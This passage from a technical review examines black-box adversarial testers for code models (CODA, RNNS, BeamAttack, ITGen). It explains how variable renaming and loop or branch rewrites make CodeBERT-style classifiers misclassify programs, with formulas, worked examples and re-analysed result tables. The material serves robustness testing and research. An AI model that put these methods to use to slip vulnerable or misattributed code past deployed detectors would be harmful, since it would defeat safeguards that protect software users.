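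With these settings, the "most similar" programs are the closest quarter of a random sample, which may not include the closest matches in the training set. Vulnerability prediction has roughly 10,000 training functions per class, so CODA samples only 2% or 3% of them for any one target. Functionality classification has about 400 per class, so a sample of 256 covers most of them. Authorship attribution has only eight training files per author, fewer than the 64 CODA would normally keep, so it has at most eight references and the similarity ranking excludes none of them.

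### Rewriting the structure

CODA changes the structure of the target input before it changes any names. Tian and colleagues give naturalness as the reason. In their view, a `while` loop looks as natural as the `for` loop it replaces, but a new name can look out of place. They therefore bring the program as close to the references as they can by structural edits first. CODA has 20 rules for this, in four categories:

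| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | `for (i = 0; i < 9; i++) { X }` | `i = 0; while (i < 9) { X i++; }` |
| Branch | `if (A) { X } else if (B) { Y }` | `if (A) { X } if (!A && B) { Y }` |
| Calculation | `total += x;` | `total = total + x;` |
| Constant | `limit = 100;` | `int c = 100; limit = c;` |

Many of the rules come in pairs that undo each other, such as `for` to `while` and `while` to `for`. Some do not apply to every language, since Python, for instance, has no `++` operator. A few rewrites are safe only under certain conditions. The branch rewrite in the table can change the program's behaviour if X alters something that A depends on, because the program then evaluates A again and may get a different result. The loop rewrite fails if X contains a `continue` statement, which would skip the `i++` at the end of the `while` loop.

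CODA decides at random whether to apply a rule at each place where it fits, with a probability that depends on the references. Suppose a rule turns structure b into structure a. CODA counts how often each occurs in the selected references, n_b and n_a, and applies the rule with probability

n_a / (n_b + n_a).

For example, suppose the 64 references contain 30 `for` loops and 90 `while` loops. CODA turns each `for` loop in the target input into a `while` loop with probability 90/(30 + 90) = 0.75. The function `f1` has two `for` loops, so both would change with probability 0.75² = 0.5625, exactly one with probability 0.375, and neither with probability 0.0625.

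The reverse rule turns `while` loops into `for` loops with probability 30/120 = 0.25 and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Every loop therefore has a 75% chance of ending up as a `while` loop, whichever type it was originally, so on average the rewritten program has the same mix of loops as the references. The randomness is useful because a rule that always chose the more common form would turn every loop into a `while` loop, although a quarter of the loops in the references are `for` loops.

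CODA goes through the target input in this way M = 64 times, which gives 64 rewritten versions, some of them identical. In the example, about 36 would have two `while` loops, 24 would have one and 4 would have none. CODA hides the names again, embeds each version v with CodeBERT and computes its average similarity to the references r₁, …, r_N:

S(v) = (1/N) · Σᵢ cos(e(v), e(rᵢ)),

where e stands for the embedding. It keeps the version with the highest average and discards the other 63.

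These steps do not query the target model, but they run CodeBERT once for each of the 64 versions and once for each of the 256 sampled programs. If the target model is itself a version of CodeBERT, each run takes about as much computation as a query, though the query count excludes it. A tester can avoid much of this computation by storing the vectors of the training programs, which are the same for every target input.

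### Taking names from the references

CODA then lists the names that occur in the references but not in the target input. It pairs each variable in the target with each of these names and sorts the pairs by how similar the two names are, most similar first, so that the earliest renames are the most natural.

To measure similarity, CODA uses FastText, a method for turning words into vectors. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, designed it to cope with rare words. Older methods learned a separate vector for each word in a fixed vocabulary and had none for a word they had never met. FastText adds a marker to each end of a word, cuts the result into every possible run of three to six characters, and learns a vector z_g for each run g. The vector of a word w is the sum

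v(w) = Σ z_g, over all runs g in w, with the whole word counted as one more run.

During training, the method adjusts these vectors so that each word's vector helps to predict the words near it. Words that appear in similar surroundings therefore get similar vectors, and so do words that share many runs of letters. The name `count`, written `<count>` with its markers, has 15 pieces, and `counter` contains 10 of them. FastText can also build a vector for an unfamiliar name such as `digit_counter` from its parts, which is useful for source code because programmers often make up compound names.

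Bojanowski and colleagues compared the method's similarity scores with human judgements. On a set of rare English words, the correlation was 47, against 43 for the two older methods. On a set of common English words, it was 71, against 72 and 73. Single-letter names are more like the common words, because the name `a` has only one piece, `<a>`, so its similarity to `t` depends entirely on how programmers use the two names.

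CODA works down the sorted list one pair at a time. It skips a pair if the new name already occurs in the program. If not, it renames the variable everywhere and queries the target model. If the predicted class is no longer y, CODA has found a fault and stops. Otherwise it moves on to the next pair, and the search ends without a fault when no pairs are left.

### The example completed

With `f2` as the only reference, CODA's structural step always turns the `for` loops in `f1` into `while` loops. `f2` contains two `while` loops and no `for` loops, so the probability of rewriting each `for` loop is 2/(0 + 2) = 1. `f2` also contains `i = i + 1` and `j = j + 1` but no `++`, so by the same calculation both increments in `f1` become full assignments.

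The reference uses four names, `t`, `len`, `i` and `j`. The last two already occur in `f1`, which leaves `t` and `len` as candidates for its five variables. CODA renames `a` to `t` and `n` to `len`. In outline, the result is:

```c
void f3(int t[], int len) {
  int i = 0, j, k;
  while (i < len) {
    j = 0;
    while (j < len - i - 1) {
      // the same comparison and swap as in f1, now on the array t
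      j = j + 1;
    }
    i = i + 1;
  }
}
```

The function still sorts the array the same way, but the model now labels it a palindrome checker with 90.88% probability. The model's probability for sorting, the correct class, is therefore at most 9.12%, a drop of at least 87 percentage points.

`f3` still compares and swaps neighbouring elements, which a programmer would recognise as a sort. It doesn't extract digits or return an answer, both of which a palindrome checker would have to do. The model classifies more than 98% of the test programs in this task correctly, yet changing two loop types, two increments and two names was enough to make it misclassify this one.

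In the reference, `f2`, the variable `len` holds the number whose digits the function checks, so its name is rather misleading. In `f3`, `len` holds the length of the array, so the name describes its variable better than `n` did. CODA can use a name that doesn't make sense in the reference, as long as the model may associate it with the other class.

Tian and colleagues give the model's confidence for these three programs but not for the steps in between, so the example does not show whether changing only the names or only the loops would have changed the prediction, or whether both changes were needed.

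### Why CODA needs few queries

Tian and colleagues attribute CODA's efficiency to a smaller search space. In the example, CODA has two new names to use on five variables, which allows ten single renames and 20 double ones, or 30 in total. A tester with 60 candidate names for each of the five variables would have about 845 million ways to rename them.

The reduction is less clear with 64 references. If they supply 100 new names in total, and no two variables can share a name, five variables have more than 9 billion possible combinations. That is far fewer than if every legal name were allowed, but more than in the example with 60 candidates per variable, so the smaller pool cannot be the whole explanation.

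The larger saving comes from how CODA searches the space. It follows a single path, fixed in advance by the similarity of the names, and makes at most one query for each pair of variable and candidate name. For a function with five variables and 100 candidate names, renaming therefore takes at most 500 queries. ALERT's genetic algorithm alone can use 1,600 for a function with five variables, in 25 rounds of 64 variants.

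CODA can plan its edits in advance because the reference programs already indicate how to change the code. ALERT has candidate names that fit the code but no indication of which ones will mislead the model, so it has to try them and measure the change in the model's probability. CODA takes its candidates from programs that the model assigns to the wrong class the attack is meant to produce, and each rename makes the attacked program more like them. CODA relies on the assumption, which it does not check, that this brings the prediction closer to changing.

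This helps with one kind of local optimum. A greedy search rejects two renames that lower the model's confidence only in combination, like those of `a` and `n` in the earlier example. There, CODA would make the first rename without checking its effect, which is to raise the confidence, then make the second and find the fault, if the references contained the right names.

CODA does not backtrack, so it cannot undo a rename that raises the probability of the correct class. Suppose the first rename lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.60, the second raises it to 0.75 and the third lowers it to 0.55. If the list then runs out, the search has failed. Without the second rename, the third might have brought the probability down to 0.40. Similarly, if the model turns out to be hard to fool with the version CODA kept from the structural step, CODA does not go back to any of the 63 others.

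CODA's order of renaming can also be inefficient because it depends only on how similar the names are. The variable that most affects the model's probability may be renamed last, and the first renames may be the least effective because they change the names least. ALERT instead starts with the variables that most affect the probability. Wen, Hu and colleagues explain in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* that RNNS does too, but measures the effect by swapping in names from a fixed list.

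A tester who has queries to spare can run CODA again on the programs where it failed. The sample of 256 programs and the structural rewrites are both random, so a second run may try different edits. This would help less on authorship attribution, because the same eight files would supply the references each time.

### What CODA requires

CODA needs labelled training programs and the target model's predictions on them. Tian and colleagues write that CODA runs the target model only to check whether a variant reveals a fault, but the tester also has to run the model on the training programs to find which ones it classifies correctly. The tester can do this once and reuse the results. For the CodeBERT classifiers, running the whole training set would add about 4 queries per target input on functionality classification and about 23 on clone detection.

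CODA needs little information from the target model. In a task with many classes, it needs the model's second-ranked class for the target input. In a task with two classes, the second class is always the other one, so the predicted label is enough at every step. Unlike ALERT, CODA could therefore test a vulnerability detector that returns only "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable".

CODA's need for training data is a bigger obstacle for an outsider. In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a black-box attacker as someone who may use public collections of code but not the target's private training data. They treat CODA as consistent with this definition, and in published experiments it is, because the models were fine-tuned on public datasets. But if a company has trained a model on its own private code, CODA needs data that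 the definition rules out.

An outsider could try to get around this by submitting public programs to the model and using its predictions as labels. That would take extra queries, and without correct labels the outsider could not remove the programs that the model gets wrong. Suitable programs would also be hard to find for some tasks. Public C code without known vulnerabilities is plentiful, but public code by one specific programmer may be scarce.

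CODA also requires a task with classes, because it takes its references from the second most probable class. Duan and colleagues therefore had to leave it out when they compared several testers on code summarisation, in which a model writes a short description of a function instead of choosing a class. Tian and colleagues had themselves left such tasks to future work.

Clone detection has classes, but the central idea fits it less well because the label belongs to a pair of programs, and testers usually change only the first. Giving the first program names from unrelated code may help make a pair of clones look different. Making two different programs look like clones is harder this way, because names taken from another pair of clones won't necessarily make the first program more similar to the second.

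Duan and colleagues also object that, on every task, CODA can use only the structures and names in its references, which are programs written for a different purpose. CODA does not adapt a borrowed edit to the lines of code where it applies it. It uses FastText to compare names without considering the code around them, whereas ALERT's candidates come from a model that takes the surrounding code as input.

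## CODA's results: what guidance from code differences adds

Despite these limits, CODA exposed faults in far more programs than CARROT or ALERT did when Tian and colleagues compared the three. An early version of their paper, Tian, Chen and Jin's *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Models of Code via Code Difference Reduction* (2023), covered ten target models built from CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. The final version added CodeT5, bringing the total to 15, one for each combination of three pre-trained models and five tasks. The researchers ran every experiment ten times and reported the averages to reduce the influence of chance.

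CARROT and ALERT ran from their published code, with the settings that each tester's own paper recommends. CARROT handled only C and C++, so it was extended to Java and Python. Its results on clone detection and authorship attribution therefore depend partly on how well the extension works. CODA's settings came from a preliminary experiment, which may have fitted CODA to these tasks more closely than its rivals were.

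### Success rates

CODA had the highest success rate on every model, at least 12 percentage points above the better of the two other methods. The figures marked "about" correct a faulty row in the paper.

| Task | Model | CARROT | ALERT | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability prediction | CodeBERT | 33.72% | 53.62% | 89.58% |
| Vulnerability prediction | GraphCodeBERT | 37.40% | 76.95% | 94.72% |
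| Vulnerability prediction | CodeT5 | 84.32% | 82.69% | 98.87% |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 20.78% | 27.79% | 44.65% |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 3.50% | 7.96% | 27.37% |
| Clone detection | CodeT5 | 12.89% | 14.29% | 42.07% |
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 44.44% | 35.78% | 79.05% |
| Authorship attribution | GraphCodeBERT | 31.68% | 61.47% | 92.00% |
| Authorship attribution | CodeT5 | 20.56% | 66.41% | 97.17% |
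| Functionality classification | CodeBERT | 44.15% | 10.04% | 56.74% |
| Functionality classification | GraphCodeBERT | 42.76% | 11.22% | 57.44% |
| Functionality classification | CodeT5 | about 13.5% | about 6.2% | about 38.6% |
| Defect prediction | CodeBERT | 71.59% | 65.15% | 95.18% |
| Defect prediction | GraphCodeBERT | 79.08% | 75.87% | 96.58% |
| Defect prediction | CodeT5 | 38.26% | 35.37% | 78.07% |
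| Average | CodeBERT | 42.94% | 38.48% | 73.04% |
| Average | GraphCodeBERT | 38.88% | 46.69% | 73.62% |
| Average | CodeT5 | 33.91% | 40.99% | 70.96% |

According to the paper's abstract, CODA found 88.05% more faults than CARROT and 72.51% more than ALERT. These are relative gains. Across all 15 models, CODA succeeded on an average of 72.5% of target inputs, 34 percentage points more than CARROT (38.6%) and 30 more than ALERT (42.1%).

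CODA's improvement over other methods can be large even where it fails on most inputs. On clone detection with GraphCodeBERT, it found more than three times as many faults as ALERT, but it found none on nearly three-quarters of the target inputs. On vulnerability prediction with CodeT5, it found only 17% more faults than CARROT, because CARROT already found faults on 84% of the target inputs.

That CodeT5 model classifies 63.83% of the test functions correctly before the attack and only 0.7% under it, but it was not very far above chance to begin with. The result on functionality classification is more informative, because CodeBERT had seemed to master that 104-class task, yet its accuracy falls from 98.18% to about 42%.

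CODA did slightly better on longer programs, perhaps because they usually have more variables and loops to edit. The rank correlation between a program's length and CODA's success was 0.17.

Tian and colleagues' table only partly supports their claim that ALERT usually outperforms CARROT and their suggestion that it searches more thoroughly. ALERT has the higher average, but CARROT did better on eight of the 15 models, including all six for functionality classification and defect prediction. ALERT did better on seven of the nine models for the other three tasks, which are the ones its own paper used.

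### Two problems with the table

The paper prints the same three CodeT5 figures, 38.26%, 35.37% and 78.07%, for both functionality classification and defect prediction. They cannot all be right, because they do not fit the averages printed beneath them. With both rows as printed, CODA's average on CodeT5 would be 78.85%, but the paper gives 70.96% and repeats that number in three other tables. The missing figure follows from the average and the other four tasks:

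5 × 70.96 − (98.87 + 42.07 + 97.17 + 78.07) = 38.62.

The same calculation gives about 13.5% for CARROT and 6.2% for ALERT. It does not show which of the two rows is wrong, but the error is probably in the functionality classification row, because with the other two models all three testers did worse on that task than on defect prediction. The headline gains follow from the printed averages, so the error does not affect them. However, CODA's success rate on functionality classification with CodeT5 was probably about half of the printed 78.07%.

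The second problem is that Tian and colleagues most likely copied six of ALERT's figures from ALERT's own paper. These figures, for vulnerability prediction, clone detection and authorship attribution on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, all match that paper to two decimal places. ALERT's genetic algorithm is randomized, so the average of ten new runs would be unlikely to reproduce all six.

This probably does little harm, because the accuracies of the six target models also match, which suggests that both papers attacked the same or very similar models. But the ten repetitions would then not apply to ALERT on these six models, and the two papers may have counted slightly different programs. ALERT's paper left out programs with no local variable to rename, on which ALERT must fail, so any bias in the copied figures would favour ALERT.

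### Queries and hours

CODA also needed fewer queries per target input than CARROT or ALERT. It made 65.73% fewer than CARROT on CodeBERT, 34.07% fewer on GraphCodeBERT and 52.97% fewer on CodeT5. Compared with ALERT, it made 78.58%, 75.31% and 70.09% fewer, respectively. Some of this difference follows from CODA's higher success rates, since a search stops once it finds a fault.

The whole experiment took 196.96 hours with CODA, 290.87 with CARROT and 374.51 with ALERT. CODA saved about a third of CARROT's time and just under half of ALERT's, but it saved about half of CARROT's queries and three-quarters of ALERT's. The time savings are probably smaller partly because choosing references and structural edits takes CODA time that the query count leaves out.

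The early version of the paper makes the hours harder to interpret. It reports 39.59 hours for CODA, 159.19 for CARROT and 198.89 for ALERT on ten models. Its relative gains in success, 79.25% and 72.20%, match the later table exactly for the same ten models, so these seem to be the same results. If the times for those models also stayed the same, CODA took 157 hours on the five CodeT5 models, CARROT took 132 and ALERT took 176.

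CODA would then have been four times as fast as CARROT on the first ten models but slower on CodeT5, even though it made about half as many queries there. Perhaps Tian and colleagues timed everything again under different conditions. The totals are not broken down by model, so the query counts are better evidence of CODA's efficiency.

### Faults that only one tester finds

On average, CODA was the only one of the three techniques to find a fault on 30.68% of target inputs. CARROT was the only one on 7.48%, and ALERT on 2.88%.

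Running all three testers on every program would therefore raise the average success rate from 72.5% to at least 82.9%. The rate could be higher because these figures leave out programs on which CARROT and ALERT both succeeded and CODA failed. CODA found no fault on 27.5% of target inputs, and another tester found one on more than a third of those. A model that withstands CODA on a program may still be wrong on a variant that CODA never tried.

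CARROT has a lower overall success rate than ALERT but finds more faults that the other methods miss. This is probably because CARROT inserts dead code, which CODA never does, while ALERT only renames variables, which CODA also does. Adding CARROT to CODA would therefore be more useful than adding ALERT, at least for a tester who has access to gradients and doesn't mind odd-looking code. In the paper's user study, CARROT's variants were by far the least natural.

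CODA also lowered the models' confidence in the correct class further than its rivals did, counting programs with and without a fault. Tian and colleagues report that its average confidence drop on CodeBERT was about twice CARROT's and six times ALERT's. The second ratio is surprising, given that CODA's success rate was less than twice ALERT's. If they averaged the gains from each task, a single task on which ALERT barely lowered the model's confidence could have inflated the ratio. The quartiles of the confidence drop are less sensitive to this, and CODA's lower quartile, median and upper quartile were at least as high as its rivals' on every task and model.

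### Removing one part of CODA at a time

CODA differs from competing methods in several ways, so its higher success rate alone does not show that the reference programs are responsible. It can rewrite loops and branches, which ALERT cannot, and it renames variables in a different order. Tian and colleagues therefore ran an ablation study, removing or replacing one part at a time to measure what each contributes. The table gives average success rates over the five tasks.

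| Version of CODA | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 73.04% | 73.62% | 70.96% |
| Random training programs as references | 30.83% | 29.49% | 26.75% |
| No structural edits | 62.73% | 62.41% | 50.74% |
| Structural rules chosen at random | 63.08% | 61.98% | 57.98% |
| No renaming | 35.14% | 26.24% | 38.21% |

Choosing references at random lowers CODA's success rate more than any other change tested on CodeBERT and CodeT5, and nearly the most on GraphCodeBERT. This version of CODA still takes names and structures from 64 programs and still works through its whole list of renames. Only the choice of programs differs, yet its success rate falls below those of both CARROT and ALERT. This is the paper's best evidence that guidance matters, because it shows that CODA's edits and search method would not beat the older testers without well-chosen references.

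The effect of the structural edits also depends on guidance. On CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, applying the rules at random changes the success rate by less than half a percentage point compared with leaving them out, a difference too small to interpret because the table does not report how much results varied between runs. Applying the rules in the proportions found in the references adds 10 to 12 points. On CodeT5, random structural edits raise the success rate by 7 points over none, and guidance adds another 13.

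Tian and colleagues point out that CODA without its structural edits allows a fairer comparison with ALERT, because both testers then only rename variables. CODA still leads by 24 percentage points on CodeBERT, 16 on GraphCodeBERT and 10 on CodeT5. Removing the structural edits eliminates about two-thirds of the complete CODA's 30-point lead on CodeT5, but less than a third of its lead on CodeBERT.

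The last row does not compare renaming and structural editing on equal terms, although it makes renaming look far more important. Without renaming, CODA tests only the one rewritten version that it selected as most similar to the references, while the complete CODA can test hundreds of variants of the same program. An average success rate of 35.14% on CodeBERT is therefore high for one query per program with no names changed, and it is close to the 38.48% that ALERT achieved with its full search.

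### The right class or the most similar programs?

The first ablation changes two things at once, because the random references are neither restricted to the second-ranked class nor chosen to resemble the target input. In a two-class task, about half of the random programs belong to the target's own class, so their names may even make the model more confident in the correct answer. In functionality classification, which has 104 classes, a random set of 64 programs would contain on average fewer than one from the second-ranked class.

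Another experiment in the paper makes it possible to separate the two. Tian and colleagues varied U, the number of programs that CODA samples from the second-ranked class before it keeps the N = 64 most similar. When U is also 64, CODA keeps everything it samples, and similarity plays no part in the choice. Setting those results beside the ablation gives a series in which the choice of references becomes steadily more selective:

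| References | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 random training programs | 30.83% | 29.49% | 26.75% |
| 64 random programs of the second-ranked class | 60.14% | 61.92% | 51.22% |
| The 64 most similar of 256 from that class | 73.04% | 73.62% | 70.96% |
| The 64 most similar of 1,024 from that class | 75.83% | 75.69% | 76.88% |

On CodeBERT, taking references from the second-ranked class adds 29 percentage points, and choosing the most similar ones from a sample of 256 adds another 13. The corresponding gains are 32 and 12 points on GraphCodeBERT, and 24 and 20 on CodeT5. Choosing the class adds more than choosing by similarity on all three models, though the first step also includes a smaller change, discarding programs that the model misclassifies, which the random set can include.

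These results support fairly well CODA's central idea that a program becomes easier to misclassify when it takes on names and structures from another class, especially when those features come from programs similar to it. The experiments do not test whether the second-ranked class is a better source than the other wrong classes. This matters only for the three tasks with more than two classes, and testing it would require a version of CODA that picks a wrong class at random.

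Quadrupling the sample from 256 to 1,024 adds only 2 or 3 points on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, and 6 on CodeT5. In functionality classification, a sample of 512 would already include every program in an average class, so a larger sample would add none.

### How many references CODA needs

Tian and colleagues also varied N, the number of references that CODA keeps.

| References kept (N) | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
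|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.08% | 31.84% | 27.05% |
| 4 | 46.33% | 46.46% | 43.71% |
| 16 | 61.07% | 60.40% | 58.19% |
| 32 | 67.12% | 66.12% | 64.82% |
| 64 | 73.04% | 73.62% | 70.96% |
| 128 | 76.38% | 74.93% | 73.25% |

With one reference, CODA succeeds on only 27% to 32% of target inputs, less often than either rival. The sorting function that became a "palindrome checker" with a single reference was therefore a favourable case. With 16 references, CODA already beats both rivals on all three models, so its lead does not depend on carefully tuning the number of references.

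Part of the improvement comes from testing more renames, since each additional reference can bring new names for CODA to try. But the number of attempts cannot explain the whole improvement, because 64 random programs also supply plenty of names and do only about as well as one well-chosen reference.

The gains shrink as N grows. Going from 64 to 128 references adds between 1 and 3 points, and Tian and colleagues chose 64 to limit the computation. They do not report query counts for the different values of N, so a tester cannot tell how many more queries the extra points would require.

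Authorship attribution does not follow this pattern. CODA has at most eight references there, yet its success rates of 79% to 97% are well above the all-task averages for 16 references. Tian and colleagues write that they never came across a class with too few programs. This is hard to reconcile with a limit of eight, unless they meant that CODA can work with fewer than 64. A few files may be enough here because using another author's identifier names removes evidence for the right author and adds evidence for a wrong one.

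## RNNS, ITGen and AdvSel: choosing which variant to query next

RNNS and ITGen use the target model's answers to predict which untested variants are most likely to make it give a wrong answer, and they query the model on those, whereas CODA fixes the order of its renames in advance. AdvSel runs the model partway on each variant, uses the partial results to make its prediction, and completes the run only for the more promising half.

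### RNNS: searching around the names that worked

RNNS only renames variables. It collects candidate names from public code, so programmers have used them in practice, and its pool is much larger than ALERT's 60 names per variable. Testing the whole pool would take far too many queries, so RNNS turns every name into a vector and uses the vectors to choose which names to test. Its encoder splits a name into tokens and averages the tokens' vectors. The encoder was trained on public code by masked language modelling and is separate from the target, so RNNS, unlike ALERT, does not need the pre-trained model on which the target was built.

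RNNS ranks the variables before it searches. It replaces each variable with 16 short names from a fixed list and measures how much the class probabilities vary. The search begins with the variable that causes the most variation.

For that variable, RNNS keeps track of two names: the one that has given the correct class its lowest probability so far, v_cur, and the previous record holder, v_pre. With E(v) for the vector of a name v, it computes

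Δe = E(v_cur) − E(v_pre)

s ← (1 − α)s + αΔe

e_seed = E(v_cur) + s.

Here Δe is the step from the old best name to the new one, and s is a running average of such steps, which starts at zero. The search vector e_seed lies a little beyond the current best name, in the direction of past improvements. RNNS queries the model on the 60 names whose vectors are most similar to e_seed, updates the values in the formula and repeats this for up to six rounds. It then keeps the best name and goes on to the next variable.

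The real vectors have many dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose that renaming `count`, at (2, 1), to `size`, at (3, 1), lowers the probability of the correct class. Then Δe = (1, 0). With α = 0.2, the value used in the experiments, s becomes (0.2, 0) and the search vector is (3.2, 1). Suppose that `length`, at (3.5, 1.5), then does better still. The new step is (0.5, 0.5), so s becomes

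0.8 × (0.2, 0) + 0.2 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.26, 0.1),

and the search vector moves to (3.76, 1.6).

With such a small α, RNNS mostly tries names similar to the best one so far. This works if names with similar vectors have similar effects on the target model. The first round has no earlier step, so RNNS tries the names most similar to the original. If none of them lowers the probability, the formula gives the same search vector again.

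*A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* compares RNNS with MHM and ALERT on 18 models, made by fine-tuning CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on each of six datasets. Java250, Python800 and C1000 contain programs labelled by the problem they solve. The table shows results averaged over the three pre-trained models.

| Dataset | Success: ALERT | Success: MHM | Success: RNNS | Queries: ALERT | Queries: MHM | Queries: RNNS |
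|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 22.8% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 1,994 | 844 | 895 |
| Vulnerability prediction | 67.7% | 70.7% | 80.1% | 807 | 582 | 446 |
| Authorship attribution | 52.9% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 996 | 708 | 899 |
| Java250 | 49.8% | 50.2% | 70.4% | 1,058 | 1,005 | 906 |
| Python800 | 54.3% | 49.3% | 72.8% | 623 | 988 | 636 |
| C1000 | 51.3% | 47.4% | 68.1% | 645 | 615 | 623 |
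| Average | 49.8% | 52.7% | 68.2% | 1,021 | 790 | 734 |

RNNS had the highest success rate on all 18 models but needed the fewest queries on only eight. On average it used 28% fewer queries than ALERT and 7% fewer than MHM, so its main advantage is finding more faults with a similar number of queries. It also changed less of the code, renaming about 3.6 variables on average in its successful variants, compared with 5.4 for MHM and 6.0 for ALERT.

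The three testers draw on different pools of names, so the table does not show how much of the advantage comes from the search. A smaller experiment on three CodeBERT models provides better evidence, because two search methods designed for ordinary text used the same pool as RNNS. Particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of partial solutions towards the best ones found, made four to seven times as many queries as RNNS and had success rates 6 to 28 points lower. A greedy method based on hashing made about half as many queries as RNNS but succeeded on only 19% to 32% of the programs, against 69% to 75% for RNNS. RNNS's search method therefore matters, but no version of RNNS picked names from the pool at random, so the experiment does not isolate the value of the search vector. Wen and colleagues later tested RNNS as a component in a controlled comparison.

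RNNS keeps names plausible by accepting a new name only if its vector has a cosine similarity above 0.85 to that of the original name and the two names differ in length by fewer than four characters. Removing both limits raised the success rate on every model. On authorship attribution with CodeBERT, the success rate rose from 73.39% to 91.74%, while the average number of queries fell from 1,030 to 448.

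### BeamAttack: starting with the statements that matter

RNNS learns about each program from scratch, whereas BeamAttack starts from what worked on other programs. Du and colleagues, who developed BeamAttack, ran MHM against CodeBERT with at most three renames per program and recorded which kind of statement the variables came from. On clone detection, MHM succeeded on 26% of programs when it renamed variables in `for` statements and 11% when it renamed those in `return` statements. On vulnerability detection, the success rate was highest for `if` statements, at 21%, and lowest for `throw` statements, at 7%.

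BeamAttack groups variables by statement type and renames the most effective group first. Its candidate names come from CodeBERT, as ALERT's can, but it regenerates them whenever the surrounding code changes. It uses beam search, which keeps the k best variants after each step instead of only one. Du and colleagues set k to 2 for clone detection, 3 for vulnerability detection and 5 for code summarisation. At the end, BeamAttack revisits the variables it has already renamed, because a name that looked poor earlier may work well after the others have changed.

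BeamAttack found more faults than ALERT in all 18 comparisons (three models on six datasets). Its average success rate was 20.85% higher in relative terms, and it made 12% fewer queries (1,690 against 1,920). Du and colleagues had not used three of the datasets to derive the order of statements, so the order carries over to other data to some extent.

### ITGen: learning from failed attempts

Huang, Sun and Yan (2025) argue in *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* that earlier testers make too little use of their failures. Even when a variant does not change the prediction, the resulting probability gives information about other variants that share some of its names. Their tester, ITGen, uses this information through bit vectors and Bayesian optimisation.

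A bit vector is a list of zeros and ones. In the simplest encoding, each variable has one bit, which is 1 if the variant renames the variable and 0 if it keeps the old name. If there are several candidate names, the vector can have one bit for each variable-name pair. Either way, a vector describes a whole combination of renames, so the search can go straight from one combination to any other instead of settling the variables one by one. This helps it escape local optima.

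Bayesian optimisation is a general method for finding the maximum of a function when each evaluation takes substantial time or resources. Here the function is the drop in the correct class's probability, and each evaluation takes a query. The method uses a surrogate model, which is a statistical model of the function that is quick to evaluate, and an acquisition rule, which chooses the next variant based on the surrogate's predictions. After each query, the method updates the surrogate with the result and chooses again.

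Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, used the method to attack classifiers of text and proteins. Their formulas show how a surrogate can learn from failures, though ITGen has its own enhanced version of the method. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts a value for every untested input together with the uncertainty of that prediction. It relies on a measure of similarity between two inputs x and x′:

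k(x, x′) = σ² · Π exp(−dᵢ/βᵢ), over all positions i,

where dᵢ is 0 if the inputs agree at position i and 1 if they differ. The more positions two inputs share, the more a result for one counts as evidence about the other. If the surrogate expects a drop of zero before any test and the measurements have no noise, its prediction m and variance v for an untested input x are

m(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ g

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x).

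X stands for the inputs tested so far, g for the drops measured on them and K for the table of similarities between them.

For example, a function might have the variables `width`, `height` and `area`, which can be renamed to `w`, `h` and `size` respectively. There are eight bit vectors, and 000 is the original program. A two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 on the original. The tester has tried two variants. Renaming only `width` (100) lowered the probability to 0.80, a drop of 0.10. Renaming only `height` (010) raised it to 0.92, a drop of −0.02. Both attempts failed because the model still predicted the correct class.

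Let σ be 0.20, and let each differing bit halve the similarity. The formula then predicts a drop of 0.05 for 101, half the drop measured on its nearest tested neighbour, 100. For 110, which combines both tested names, it predicts half the sum of the two drops, or 0.04. A common acquisition rule adds the uncertainty (the square root of the variance) to the predicted drop and picks the variant with the highest total. This favours variants with a large predicted drop and variants about which little is known.

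| Bit vector | New names | First round: drop + uncertainty | Second round: drop + uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | `size` | 0.00 + 0.17 = 0.17 | 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.27 |
| 110 | `w`, `h` | 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19 | 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19 |
| 101 | `w`, `size` | 0.05 + 0.17 = 0.22 | already tested |
| 011 | `h`, `size` | −0.01 + 0.17 = 0.16 | 0.05 + 0.17 = 0.22 |
| 111 | `w`, `h`, `size` | 0.02 + 0.19 = 0.21 | 0.14 + 0.17 = 0.31 |

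In the first round, 101 has the highest total. Suppose the model gives that variant a probability of 0.61, a drop of 0.29. The variant also fails, but the drop is much larger than the surrogate predicted. Updating the surrogate raises its predictions for the other variants that use `size`, and 111 now has the highest total. If the model gives 111 a probability of 0.43, the tester has found a fault.

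A greedy search that began with `height` would have rejected `h` permanently and stopped at 0.61. The surrogate can still recommend a combination that includes `h`, because one bad result does not rule it out.

The example fixes how much each bit matters, but Lee and colleagues estimate this from the results. If changing the element at position i has a large effect, the estimate of βᵢ becomes small. The importance of each position can therefore change during the search, whereas ALERT ranks the variables once at the start. The predictions also take computing time, because the time needed to invert K grows with the cube of the number of tested inputs. Lee and colleagues reduce this time by dividing long inputs into blocks and using only part of the history.

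Huang and colleagues tested ITGen on nine code models, for both understanding and generation tasks. On average, its success rate was 47.98% higher than ALERT's and 69.70% higher than BeamAttack's. If these are relative gains, ITGen would succeed on about 59% of programs when ALERT succeeds on 40%.

The two gains also suggest that ALERT did better than BeamAttack, whereas Du and colleagues found the opposite. Duan and colleagues used ITGen and BeamAttack as baselines for a tester called Strike. On clone detection, they measured average success rates of 20.65% for ITGen, 17.85% for ALERT and 14.16% for BeamAttack. These results support ITGen's lead and ALERT's advantage over BeamAttack, but ITGen's relative gain over ALERT is only 16%. The size of the improvement evidently depends a good deal on the task and the setup.

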